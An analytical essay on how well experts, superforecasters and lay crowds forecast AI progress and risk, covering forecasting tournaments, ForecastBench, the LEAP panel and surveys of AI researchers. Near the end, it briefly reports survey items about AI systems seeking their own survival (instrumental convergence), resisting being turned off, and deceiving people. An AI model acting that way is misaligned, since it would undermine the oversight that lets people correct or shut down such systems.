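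Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, offered another way to judge credibility, and people with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the experts in the top fifth, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3 per cent rather than 12, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so their advantage may come partly from knowing each other's opinions.

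### Why a crowd's median can beat most of its members

The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which on a bell curve is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median also beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat one that extended the past trend.

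On any single question, the median answer is at least as close to the truth as half of the crowd. If the true number is above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and vice versa. The half on the wrong side may change from question to question.

Suppose a crowd's median answer misses the truth by half a standard deviation of the members' answers on each of 38 questions, and each member's errors are unrelated across questions. About 34 per cent of members are then closer to the truth than the median on a given question, but only about one member in 70 is closer on more than half of the questions. Real forecasters beat the median more often than this because some are consistently better than others.

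Averaging cannot remove an error that most members of a crowd share. If the median forecast misses by two standard deviations, almost half of the members are closer to the truth than the median, and the same people will be closer on the next question if the same mistake affects both. This is the danger with AI, where nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, and a crowd ten times larger would have had the same median.

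Averaging also doesn't make an unskilled crowd as good as a skilled one. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives error scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters (lower is better). Adding weak members to a strong group can make its combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The ten best programs combined scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, and all 274 combined scored 12.08 below. Organizers can avoid this by giving more weight to people with a good record, since past performance is the best predictor of later accuracy once enough of it exists (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* tests such weights).

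When two groups in a crowd disagree, the crowd's median depends on how many people the organizers recruited from each. If the organizers pooled the 88 superforecasters and 30 experts who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, the median would lie much closer to the superforecasters' 2 per cent than to the experts' 12 per cent. With 30 superforecasters and 88 experts, it would lie much closer to 12 per cent.

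### Social scientists against a lay crowd

In the tournament the public did far worse than the experts, but in another large comparison lay people did about as well as social scientists. The Forecasting Collaborative, organized by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, asked teams of social scientists in spring 2020 to forecast 12 trends in American society month by month over the following year. The trends included life satisfaction, political polarization, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data. The researchers then gave the same data and questions to 802 Americans on Prolific.

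The 86 teams of scientists were no more accurate overall than the lay participants. They did significantly better on four trends (life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of gender bias) and no better on the other eight. In a further analysis, there was substantial evidence of an advantage only for life satisfaction. The scientists beat all three of the simple statistical rules that the researchers tried, such as continuing a straight line, on just one of the 12 trends. When 120 teams forecast again six months later, they beat all three rules on five trends.

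The paper describes its lay benchmark as the wisdom of the crowd, meaning the average of the lay forecasts. But its main test compares the errors of individual participants with those of the teams, so the 802 people matched the scientists without averaging.

The first year of the pandemic was a hard time to forecast anything about society, and the past trends came from before it. Still, scientists were more accurate when they had researched the topic and when they based their forecasts on past data and simple models. The result is best read as a warning against relying on general credentials, since a doctorate in social science did not help people forecast a trend they had never studied. It also fits the view that skilled judgment depends on feedback, because few social scientists make monthly predictions and find out whether they were right.

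The lay participants who did well had the relevant data in front of them. The contrast with the tournament suggests that researchers who use crowdworkers to forecast AI capabilities could at least show them the recent trend, which might remove much of their disadvantage.

### ForecastBench

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which tests how well language models forecast and compares them with people. It collects questions automatically from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). All the questions concern future events, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data.

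The original measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In 2024, members of the public and superforecasters answered 200 of ForecastBench's questions. The public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters' median and ahead of every language model. This looks very different from the tournament, where the public was 1.82 standard deviations behind. One likely reason is that ForecastBench scores the median of the whole public sample, while the tournament compared individuals.

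According to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd place by October 2025. Superforecasters were still first with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On market questions, GPT-4.5 had copied many of its answers from the market prices it was given, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

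The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, places systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no model had done before. Superforecasters had again underestimated AI progress. In February, their median forecast was that AI would beat their score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

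Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. The Metaculus contest, which used live human opponents, also suggested that machines were catching up. The professionals led by 0.26 points, which was far from significant, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

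The rankings also depend on whether one compares crowds or individuals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Similarly, in studies of stand-ins, comparing the median of 1,000 crowdworkers with the answers of individual experts gives the crowdworkers an advantage, because their errors can cancel out. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the crowdworkers know as much as the experts.

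Human baselines from 2024 are also becoming harder to repeat because forecasters now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. If online participants consult a chatbot without disclosing it, a new public sample might produce forecasts close to the experts' because of the chatbot rather than the participants' own knowledge.

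For near-term questions with clear answers, a researcher who only wants an accurate forecast may no longer need human participants. Most decisions about AI risk instead depend on conditional forecasts, such as how a licensing rule would change the chance of a serious accident. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges. Human forecasts of this kind are also hard to score, because we can observe the outcome only with the rule or without it, not both.

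## A monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public

The 2022 tournament recorded its participants' beliefs over four months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue until 2028. Every month it sends new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. It also repeats some questions so that researchers can check whether the groups agree and whether their views change together. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project and its first three rounds, which the institute calls waves.

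The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy at organizations such as RAND and Brookings. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel is therefore close to the target population in studies of what experts tell governments, but it is a stand-in sample in studies of what the leaders of AI laboratories think.

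The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not all participants answer every survey, and the second wave drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing, far more effort than participants of any kind put into most online studies.

### What reweighting can correct

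Most members of the public group were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the American population, counting the answers of underrepresented groups more and those of overrepresented groups less.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a sample have a degree, compared with 35 per cent of the population. Weighting by education counts each graduate's answer 35/60 = 0.58 times and each non-graduate's 65/40 = 1.63 times. If graduates expect AI to assist with 14 per cent of work hours and non-graduates expect 8 per cent, the sample's average falls from 11.6 to 10.1 per cent. The weighted average is correct for the population if the graduates in the sample think like other graduates, and the non-graduates like other non-graduates. Weighting reduces precision, so the average from these 1,000 people would be about as reliable as an unweighted average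 from 790.

People who regularly take part in research may not think like others of the same age and education. They may read more news, enjoy forecasting more or know more about AI. If nearly everyone in the sample is like this, weighting cannot correct for it, because the sample has too few other people whose answers could count for more. The same problem affects Druckman and Kam's formula when a moderator barely varies.

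Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or confused respondents caused the gap between the public and the experts. They compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. This makes low effort a less likely explanation. But everyone in the comparison had taken part in earlier studies, so it provides no information about Americans who never take part in studies. If knowing more about AI leads people to expect more progress, the gap between experts and Americans in general is probably wider than the panel suggests.

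### The gaps in the first three waves

According to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71 per cent of cases and more in 21 per cent, while in 9 per cent the two were statistically indistinguishable (figures are rounded). For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 per cent.

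The groups' forecasts overlap a lot, which the medians do not show. The institute calculated that a randomly chosen expert was 16 per cent more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance here means 50 per cent, the expert would expect faster progress in about 58 of every 100 such pairs. A researcher could therefore predict fairly well which group would expect faster progress overall, but could hardly tell from one person's forecast whether that person was an expert.

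Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts in 69 per cent of forecasts, expected less progress in 26 per cent and expected more in 4 per cent. The public was indistinguishable from experts in 9 per cent. Superforecasters may be much better stand-ins for experts than the public is, but these percentages exaggerate the difference. With the numbers who answered the second wave, the standard error of a gap between experts and 58 superforecasters is about twice that of a gap between experts and 1,022 members of the public, so a gap with the superforecasters must be about twice as large to count as a difference.

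On some questions, the superforecasters were further from the experts than the public was.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his forecast for autonomous vehicles in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. These vehicles provided 0.27 per cent of trips at the end of 2024, and Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3 per cent. Mayland suspected that the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and physical obstacles,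 which do not disappear just because AI improves. This reasoning requires no special knowledge of AI, which may explain why generalists can often match specialists on questions about how fast people adopt a technology.

The four types of expert gave similar forecasts. The institute compared each pair of groups on every forecast with a clear link to AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent. The institute describes this as similar to the result expected by chance, which would be about 20.

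This is weak evidence that economists and computer scientists hold similar views because the samples are small, a problem that also affected the small elite samples in Kertzer's meta-analysis. In the second wave, 63 computer scientists and 60 economists answered. A comparison of groups this size can reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more, and it would miss a gap of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time. The results rule out very large overall differences between the two groups, but moderate differences remain possible on many questions.

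### The scenario question

The most criticized result came from a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant to humans. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent.

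Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found two mistakes in this. The question asked which scenario would match reality best, so an expert who expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to choose it. More seriously, the question asked for the percentage of the panel's members who would choose each scenario in 2030, not for a probability.

An expert's prediction of the panel's vote can be very different from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10 per cent to choose it if it does not, so her best prediction of the vote is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 per cent. Another expert thinks the chance is 40 per cent but expects a more divided panel, with 45 per cent choosing the rapid scenario if it happens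 and 10 per cent if it does not. His prediction is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 10, which is also 24 per cent. The 24 per cent alone is not enough to work out how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is.

The institute asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives researchers a result against which to score the forecasts. After the criticism, it reworded both the report and the launch post to state that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

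The correction cannot show how panellists understood the question when they answered it. One superforecaster on the panel wrote in a forum comment that he had misread it, and the description of the scenarios ran to several pages. The institute had already excluded another question, about students' use of AI, because so many respondents misinterpreted it. If members of the public misread such questions more often than experts do, some of the gaps between the groups come from misreading rather than different beliefs about AI. The simplest remedy would be to ask for the probability of each scenario before asking for the panel's vote.

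### Experts as stand-ins for laboratory leaders

The institute had used the 23 per cent figure to support its claim that experts expect much slower progress than the people who run AI companies, but the claim does not depend on it. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In May, he said AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, agreed in August with a social media user who expected AI and robots to replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent if the existing trend continued.

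If these leaders meant what they said, experts are poor stand-ins for them. A policy analyst who assumed that Anthropic's leaders shared the panel's median view of the next five years would misjudge why the company hurries and why it sometimes stops.

Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry participants worked for one of five leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. The sample is therefore a poor test of whether employees of AI companies are especially optimistic, a popular idea that the institute suggests its results call into question. If the 20 expected a full standard deviation more progress than the other 56, the average for the whole industry group would be only about 0.26 standard deviations higher than if they thought like everyone else, and a comparison with the 68 economists would detect this difference only about a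 third of the time. Most of the 20 also probably do not decide when to release a model.

A leader's public statement may not be comparable with a survey answer. Amodei said that unemployment *could* reach 10 to 20 per cent. A panellist whose median forecast is a small rise in employment might well agree that unemployment could reach that level, and might give it a probability of 10 per cent. The institute compared a possibility that worried one person with the median of other people's forecasts.

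Leaders and panellists may also be describing different events. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected something that could reasonably be called artificial general intelligence in perhaps five to ten years. When the institute later asked its panel about such systems, it defined them as outperforming the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Hassabis might give a later date for systems that meet this definition.

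Company leaders may gain from sounding confident to investors, recruits and governments, while the panel rewards its members for saying what they think by scoring their forecasts. But leaders have seen unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy, so their optimism may be better informed than the experts' caution. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five types of expert, concludes that each type has different weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

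The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In January 2025, Hassabis had said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of them, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Panellists who gave high forecasts often treated Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to contribute anything serious to these problems.

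OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. He was slightly early and wrong about the company, but he came much closer than the independent authority, despite being an executive with a commercial interest. Other statements have been less accurate. In December 2024, Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the best model on a leading test could still reach an 80 per cent success rate only on software tasks that take a human expert up to about an hour and a half.

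The institute could ask a few laboratory leaders the panel's questions in confidence, which would allow a proper comparison, though the leaders might refuse. It could more easily publish separate forecasts for the panellists who work at the five companies. Their median would be imprecise, but they are much closer to the decisions than a professor or a think-tank analyst is.

### How the groups changed their minds

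In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

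| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, while the gap between the public and experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. A researcher using the public to track how experts were reacting to AI news would have concluded that hardly anything had changed.

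These changes resemble treatment effects, with nine months of AI news as the treatment, but nobody assigned the news at random or made sure that everyone saw it. The public may have reacted less because they heard less. Giving a randomly chosen half of each group the same two-page briefing on recent progress would show whether this was the reason or whether the public responds less to the same information. Individual answers also varied: of those who answered twice, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one.

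Superforecasters have also become less cautious than the experts on some questions. In the first three waves, they usually expected less progress when the two groups differed. But they expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. Many superforecasters thought such a win would mean little, and Good Judgment complained that the institute's blog post had left this out. In the spring wave, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

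The groups' forecasts for general AI were closer. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a roughly 40 per cent chance by 2050 and about a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

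### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The most recent waves come closer to an experiment because the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the same outcome under slow and rapid AI progress, so everyone responded to the same described change. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but the difference between the scenarios was smaller in both groups.

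The stand-ins again got the direction of the effect right but understated its size, as the students did in the experiment with Chicago traders. But like the MPs who read two nuclear threats, people who forecast under two scenarios may exaggerate the difference between them. Experts may exaggerate it more, because they are expected to have a theory about what AI does.

The groups differed more in their risk forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives each group's median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. The public was the least worried group here, although the graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament had been more pessimistic than the experts about human extinction.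 These results do not contradict each other, because the questions and samples differ, but a researcher could accurately cite one as evidence that the public worries more than experts and the other as evidence that it worries less.

The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Different expectations about the pace of progress could therefore explain much of the disagreement over risk. A group that expects slow progress will seem less worried about AI, even if it considers rapid progress just as dangerous as other groups do.

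### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so one problem more or less would have moved the score by nearly 7 points. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

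Something similar happened in the spring wave, when the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by the research organization METR. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's median and was less than 20 minutes below the experts'.

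The most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize question. In 2025, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2027, rising to 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted it. With OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, AI had helped to solve two of the six remaining problems within three months.

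Under the panel's rules, however, the question is still open. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without AI. The two-year wait rules out acceptance before autumn 2028. The wait lasted seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. The institute issued a statement on the proof in December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not meet the institute's rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof.

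Mayland had read these rules and put the chance for 2027 at 2 per cent, since a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. The median expert's 10 per cent suggests that many panellists ignored the waiting period and forecast when a proof would appear. Under the official rules, the 10 per cent forecast will get an excellent Brier score of (0.1 - 0)² = 0.01, but if the panellists meant the appearance of a proof, it gets a very poor score of (0.1 - 1)² = 0.81.

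The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of a solution by 2040, and the waiting period explains little of the remaining 40 per cent. One event cannot prove that forecast wrong, but a proof 14 years before the deadline fits the other evidence that experts expected slower progress. Mayland gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

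On this question, experts, superforecasters and the public gave much the same forecasts. A study comparing the groups in 2025 could correctly have reported that the public was an excellent stand-in for the experts, even though both groups made the same mistake.

In the panel's risk survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the question's wording because the models were already public.

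The forecasts that have failed so far are not a fair sample of all the panel's forecasts. If experts predict that a score will reach 33 per cent in 2030, they are shown to be too cautious as soon as a model reaches it early, but they can't be shown to be too optimistic until the end of 2030. Early results will therefore always make forecasters look too cautious. The 2022 tournament avoided this problem by scoring questions whose dates had passed, and it still found that forecasters underestimated AI progress on tests. But its experts were too optimistic about climate technology, and experts' forecasts for autonomous vehicles and AI-discovered drugs, which depend on regulators and factories as well as on AI, may also prove too optimistic.

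## Surveys of AI researchers, officials and voters

Researchers who compare stand-ins with experts usually treat the experts' answer as the standard and measure how far the stand-ins are from it. One weakness of this approach is that the experts can be wrong, as the monthly panel's experts were when they were far too cautious about AI in mathematics. Another is that, in surveys of AI researchers, the experts' answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded and who counts as an expert.

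### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes its largest round, which 2,778 researchers took in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team tried to reach everyone who had recently published at one of five conferences or in one journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. It offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply.

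About 15 per cent of those invited took part, which is normal for a survey of this size, and 95 per cent of them finished. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate. People with a first degree from Asia took part slightly less often than average, and those who did expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of its risks. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5 per cent, as everyone else, so a greater willingness to take part among worried people cannot explain that figure.

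These checks are better than those in most surveys, but they cannot show what the 85 per cent who did not reply think. In one question, 58 per cent of respondents gave advanced AI at least a 5 per cent chance of "extremely bad" long-run consequences, such as extinction. They make up about 9 per cent of everyone invited (0.15 × 58), so the share among all invitees could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of the others agreed, to 94 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range requires assuming that people who did not reply resemble those who did.

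### How wording changed the answers

The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the probability at three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both versions ask for the same beliefs, but the two halves gave very different answers. A different group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same event.

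| Question | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the years | 17 |
| Every task, respondents name the probabilities | 34 |
| Every task, both versions combined | 24 (2047) |
| Every occupation | 93 (2116) |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the last two rows differ by almost 70 years. Small differences in wording and order may explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

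Researchers' forecasts vary with the wording of the question, which makes it hard to say how far a stand-in sample is from the experts. If crowdworkers gave a median of 30 years for every task, for example, their forecast would be 13 years later than that of researchers asked to name years and 4 years earlier than that of researchers asked to name probabilities. Randomly assigning the two wordings within both groups would show the gap under each wording, and whether the change of wording moves crowdworkers' answers as much as researchers'.

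The questions about extinction show that medians can mislead. Each respondent saw one of three versions. The median was 5 per cent for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10 per cent in a version that counted only disasters caused by humans losing control of AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the researchers as a group seem to contradict themselves. But many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them give 10 or more. About 47 per cent did so in the broad version and 51 per cent in the narrow one, a difference small enough to be chance. If a study finds that the experts' median is twice the public's, that gap may also be due to rounding and chance.

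A bigger worry is that people may give figures like 5 per cent when they think the risk is tiny. The graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament gave risks about a million times lower when the question asked for odds. Grace doubts that this affects AI researchers much, because someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and rounds to a whole number would write 0 or 1. The argument is reasonable, but the graduates' answers did shift by this much. Giving a random half of the researchers the odds version would test whether theirs do too.

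A survey's headline dates depend on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment calls.

### Results that date quickly

The combined forecast for when AI could do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and summarized the results in the paper's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Some of the 2023 forecasts already look badly wrong. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.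 Differences between a crowd's answers from 2026 and experts' answers from 2023 therefore partly reflect three years of news.

Opinions on policy may have changed too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions were worded differently, which could account for part of the rise.

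### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts defined experts by their publications. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a broader definition that included people with a year of postgraduate work in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 100 of them doctoral students, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The table shows how strongly each group agreed with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

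| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry roughly agree, while the safety researchers differ from both. The choice of whom to survey can therefore change what "experts" appear to think. A sample of half academics and half safety researchers would average 2.4 on the first statement, which counts as disagreement, while academics alone average 3.3, slightly on the side of agreement. The safety researchers' averages are also uncertain. Each is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7), so they probably come from only seven people.

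Field found that the least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (His abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent.) Field suggests that better explanations of these concepts might help. But worry could instead be the cause of familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave risk estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had not.

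Researchers at universities and companies also differ in their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. A survey of conference authors, most of whom do not work at these companies, could miss the views of the people closest to the decisions. On the use of training data, academics studying AI sided with the public in a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), in which 25 per cent of AI industry workers and 20 per cent of the British public thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data.

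Nobody has a complete list of AI experts, or an agreed definition of who counts as one. A survey's response rate shows how many of the people on its mailing list replied, but even a perfect rate would not show that the list represents the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of AI experts may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose a career in it.

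### A panel that answered three times

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get more considered answers by using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. The panellists give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers, and can then change their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people who misread a definition correct themselves. However, panellists may converge because they have grown tired of disagreeing.

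In late 2025, a panel of 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They estimated the probability of five levels of harm, the highest being a catastrophe, such as one with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming organizations carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

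The panellists' answers varied widely. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 17 points if 50 people rated this risk, and about 24 points if 100 did. Many panellists must therefore have given figures far below 21.5 per cent, and some far above it. High answers can also pull up an average. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9 per cent and the median 5.

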